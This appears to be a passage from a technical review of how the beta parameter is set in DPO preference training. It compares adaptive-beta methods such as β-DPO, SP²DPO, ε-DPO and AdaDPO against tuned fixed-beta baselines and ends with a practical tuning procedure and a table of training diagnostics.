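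The table gives win rates on the original dialogue data.

| Method | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with beta at 0.1 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Varying beta only | 27.2 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
| Varying beta and filtering | 30.2 | 48.7 | 57.1 |

The paper reports relative improvements of more than 10%, which correspond to gains of 4.0 to 5.9 percentage points for the full method. Varying beta without the filter gained only 1.0, 0.7 and 3.7 points, so most of the improvement for the two smaller models depended on discarding pairs.

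Beta may not vary much under this rule. The average margin over 64 randomly chosen pairs has one-eighth the standard deviation of a single margin. If a single margin has a standard deviation of 1 and α is 0.6, beta typically stays within about 8% of its base value.

The running average also removes the difference between datasets that motivated the method. If every pair is distant, M₀ rises along with the margins, and beta stays near 0.1. The rule can adjust beta between easy and hard batches within a run, but it cannot raise beta to 0.5 for a whole dataset that needs it.

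Another test mixed close and distant pairs in different proportions. Ordinary DPO's win rate was 50.2% with 10% distant pairs and 29.2% with 40%. Varying beta by batch raised these rates to 57.7% and 34.9%, but the win rate still fell steeply as the share of distant pairs grew. Comparing it with a fixed beta of 0.3 or 0.5 on the same mixtures would have been a more demanding test.

Wu and colleagues also applied the formula to each pair separately. When 40% of the pairs were distant, the win rate dropped to 16.8%, well below ordinary DPO. They found that per-pair adjustment spread the margins more widely, and they attribute the drop to betas that were too high or too low for individual pairs.

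The formula suggests how this could happen. With α at 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, a pair whose margin is two standard deviations below average gets a beta of −0.02. A negative beta would train the model towards the rejected response, so the formula needs a lower limit on beta to work on single pairs.

Adjusting beta for each pair did badly even when the margins came from an outside reward model instead of the policy. In a test with SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fixed beta gave a length-controlled win rate of 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2. Adjusting beta for each batch gave 54.9%, and adjusting it for each pair gave 49.1%.

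### Setting beta for each pair

Two later methods do set beta per pair, and both keep it within narrower bounds. In *SP²DPO*, He and colleagues fix the values before training. A language model reads both responses and names the main difference between them, such as safety, factual accuracy or style. It also rates the size of the difference and its own confidence that the label is right, each from 0 to 1. Then

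β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

A clear factual error rated 0.9 for both size and confidence gets a beta of 0.25. A stylistic difference rated 0.3 for size and 0.5 for confidence gets 0.07. The formula does not include the type of difference, so a safety problem and a stylistic one with the same ratings get the same beta.

By default, three language models each rate every pair with three prompts. The method takes the median over prompts, then averages the resulting betas over models. The 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs require about 540,000 ratings, which a developer can reuse for other policies.

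He and colleagues compared the method with the best of three fixed betas (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) and with random betas between 0.03 and 0.3. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Best fixed beta | Random betas | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.45 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.08 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.57 | – | – | 31.23 |
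| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.80 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The default beat random betas on all three models that had both results, so the ratings probably contain useful information. But it never beat the best fixed beta. On two models, the scores in the last column are higher than those of the best fixed beta, by 0.1 and 1.1 points. However, each of those scores is the best of at least nine annotation set-ups, chosen on the same benchmark, while the best fixed beta was chosen from only three values. The fixed betas tested also went no lower than 0.1, although other studies of UltraFeedback used 0.01.

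*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, a method that adjusts beta during training. For each pair, the method estimates what the policy would look like at a slightly lower or higher beta. This needs no extra training, because a lower beta corresponds to moving the policy's token logits a little further from the reference model's, and a higher beta to moving them closer.

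A pair's beta becomes β/(1 + ε) if the log-probability difference between its chosen and rejected responses grows as beta falls, and β/(1 − ε) if the difference grows as beta rises. With ε at 0.05 and beta at 0.1, these values are about 0.095 and 0.105. The average beta across the batch then becomes the starting beta for the next step, so small changes can accumulate over a run.

For whole responses, this test is equivalent to checking the sign of the implicit margin. Moving the policy further from the reference model increases the size of the margin, whether it is positive or negative. The method should therefore lower beta for pairs in the right order and raise it for pairs in the wrong order, although the token-level estimate follows this rule only approximately. Lee and colleagues confirmed that the pairs whose beta would rise had smaller margins on average.

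Lee and colleagues want a stronger signal from pairs that confuse the model, so their rule is the opposite of Wu and colleagues' rule, which lowers beta when margins are small. The risk is that a wrong label also produces a negative margin, and a higher beta strengthens the update on that pair too.

Other methods get information about preference strength from different sources. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) uses a reward model, which gives finer control than a batch average. *MixDPO* (2026) treats preference strength as a random variable, to represent a population whose preferences vary in strength.

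### How adaptive methods compare with a tuned fixed beta

Both opposing rules beat ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the DPO baseline may not have been well tuned. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger baseline on the same model with nearly the same set-up. They ran ordinary DPO at every combination of four betas (0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

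They gave their own method the same 16 combinations. It keeps beta for the rejected response but multiplies the chosen response's beta by

exp(chosen log-ratio per token − rejected log-ratio per token)

up to a limit of 2. This is meant to stop training from suppressing rejected responses faster than it promotes chosen ones. For two 200-token responses with log-ratios of +2 and −8, the factor is only 1.05. If the gap reaches 100 nats, it is 1.65.

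The next table combines the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from the two papers. Lee and colleagues copied the results for *β-DPO* and their DPO baseline from earlier reports.

| Method | Reported by | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Lee and colleagues | 26.0 | 40.3 | 14.3 |
| *β-DPO* | Lee and colleagues | 26.0 | 43.4 | 17.4 |
| ε-DPO | Lee and colleagues | 26.0 | 46.4 | 20.4 |
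| DPO, best of 16 settings | Chen and colleagues | 28.5 | 46.4 | 17.9 |
| *AdaDPO*, best of 16 settings | Chen and colleagues | 28.5 | 48.3 | 19.8 |

Tuned DPO reached the same score as ε-DPO, but the starting model scored 2.5 points higher in Chen and colleagues' evaluation, so it is fairer to compare gains over the starting model. Tuned DPO gained about as much as β-DPO and 2.5 points less than ε-DPO. Much of the apparent benefit of adapting beta could therefore come from comparing it with a poorly tuned fixed beta.

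*AdaDPO* led tuned DPO by 1.9 points, and each score has a standard error of 1.8. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, DPO led by 1.4 points, with overlapping confidence intervals. The more persuasive evidence is *AdaDPO*'s higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 combinations, although it led in only nine by uncorrected win rate.

Hyperparameters affected the results more than the choice of method did in these experiments. At a beta of 0.01, *AdaDPO* scored 44.2 with the better of two learning rates, about 4 points below its best result across the hyperparameter grid.

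Lee and colleagues also plotted quality against KL divergence on Anthropic's dialogue data, training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model at betas of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model, according to an automatic judge. This is better evidence for adapting beta than the comparison with copied baselines, because it tests both methods over a range of betas, but it covers only one small model and one dataset.

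### Settings in the pair-selection studies

If the best beta depends on the pairs, studies of pair selection may get different results just because they use different betas. The table lists the settings from three such studies. The gap is the difference in log-ratios at which a pair's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.27.

| Study | Beta | Gap | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Llama base | 0.01 | 100 nats | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
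| Xiao and colleagues, Llama Instruct and Mistral base | 0.01 | 100 nats | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Xiao and colleagues, Mistral Instruct | 0.1 | 10 nats | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Gao and colleagues, all weights | 0.01 | 100 nats | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| Gao and colleagues, added weights, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 100 nats | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Gao and colleagues, added weights, 7,000 pairs | 0.01 | 100 nats | 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
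| Wu and colleagues, default | 0.1 | 10 nats | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Mistral Instruct was the only model that Xiao and colleagues trained with a beta of 0.1, and its performance fell least when they used the worst of 200 samples as the rejected response. The higher beta may have protected it against very distant pairs, but the model itself could equally be the reason.

Beta may also help explain why Pan and colleagues, unlike Xiao and colleagues, found no harm in taking rejected responses from the worst tier. Pan and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 when they tested newly sampled rejected responses. If they also used it in the tier experiment, each pair would have lost its influence after the policy had moved a tenth as far as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Pan and colleagues' worst responses were also much less extreme, so beta is at most part of the explanation.

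The dispute over hard pairs is more difficult to assess. Gao and colleagues varied the learning rate to test whether it explained the harm from hard pairs, but kept beta at 0.01. At that value, a wrongly labelled pair can keep pushing the policy over hundreds of nats. Raising beta would limit this, but it would also make the gradients from easy pairs shrink sooner, leaving hard pairs with a larger share of each update. It is unclear from theory which effect would be stronger, and the advice to discard hard pairs rests on evidence from a single beta.

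Datasets of different sizes can also need different learning rates, which makes them harder to compare. When Gao and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, the best learning rate was 4 to 30 times higher on the 7,000-pair dataset than on UltraFeedback. One likely reason is that the smaller dataset gives about 110 updates per epoch, while UltraFeedback gives more than 900. Keeping a tenth of the pairs without retuning the learning rate could therefore leave a model undertrained, whichever pairs remain.

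### A tuning procedure

Since beta has little effect until the log-ratio gaps have grown, it makes sense to tune the learning rate first. For responses of a few hundred tokens, a practical order is:

1. Set beta to 0.1 and try learning rates of 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, if training all the weights.
2. Take the two best learning rates and try betas of 0.03 and 0.3 with each.
3. Build a second dataset with the same prompts and chosen responses but closer or more distant rejected ones. Train on it at all three betas, using the best learning rate.

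This takes ten runs, compared with 18 for testing every combination of three learning rates, three betas and two datasets. The third step matters because the best beta for the original pairs may be wrong for the new ones. A starting beta of 0.01 or lower is more suitable for responses of several thousand tokens, because the gaps add up over more tokens.

Each run should save checkpoints from early on, since quality can peak within the first quarter of an epoch. At each checkpoint, the developer should record:

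- the average log-ratios of chosen and rejected responses, separately;
- the implicit margin on held-out pairs, also divided by beta so that runs with different betas are comparable;
- the KL divergence from the reference model, estimated on newly sampled responses;
- the quality and length of those responses, according to a judge that did not label the training pairs.

No single measurement is enough to choose a setting, but certain combinations suggest what to change.

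| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps and KL divergence stay small, quality hardly changes | Steps too small, or pairs too similar | A higher learning rate, then more distinct pairs |
| Quality still rising at the end of the run | Training too short or beta too high | More updates, then a lower beta |
| Training margins grow, held-out margins do not | Memorised pairs or wrong labels | Fewer passes, and new judgements for low-margin pairs |
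| Held-out margins and KL divergence rise, quality falls | Over-optimisation | An earlier checkpoint, then a higher beta |
| Training loss falls quickly, quality improves little | Rejected responses too easy | Closer rejected responses, or a higher beta |
| Chosen log-ratio and quality both fall | Harmful likelihood displacement | Removing pairs that differ only in wording, or adding a supervised term |

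A falling chosen log-ratio needs no remedy if the quality of the model's responses is still improving. If quality is falling too, the developer should read the new responses to see what the model is producing instead of the chosen ones.

When selecting data makes the dataset smaller, a random subset of the same size is a useful control. Without it, the developer cannot tell whether an improvement came from the selection or from training for fewer steps.

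The final settings should be chosen on different prompts from those used in the tuning runs. If 16 settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1.8 points, the best would still appear about 3 points better than average. Scores on the same prompts share some of their error, so the real gap is probably smaller, but it could still exceed the differences between most of the adaptive methods. Repeating the two best settings with new random seeds takes two more runs and gives a fair baseline for testing an adaptive beta.
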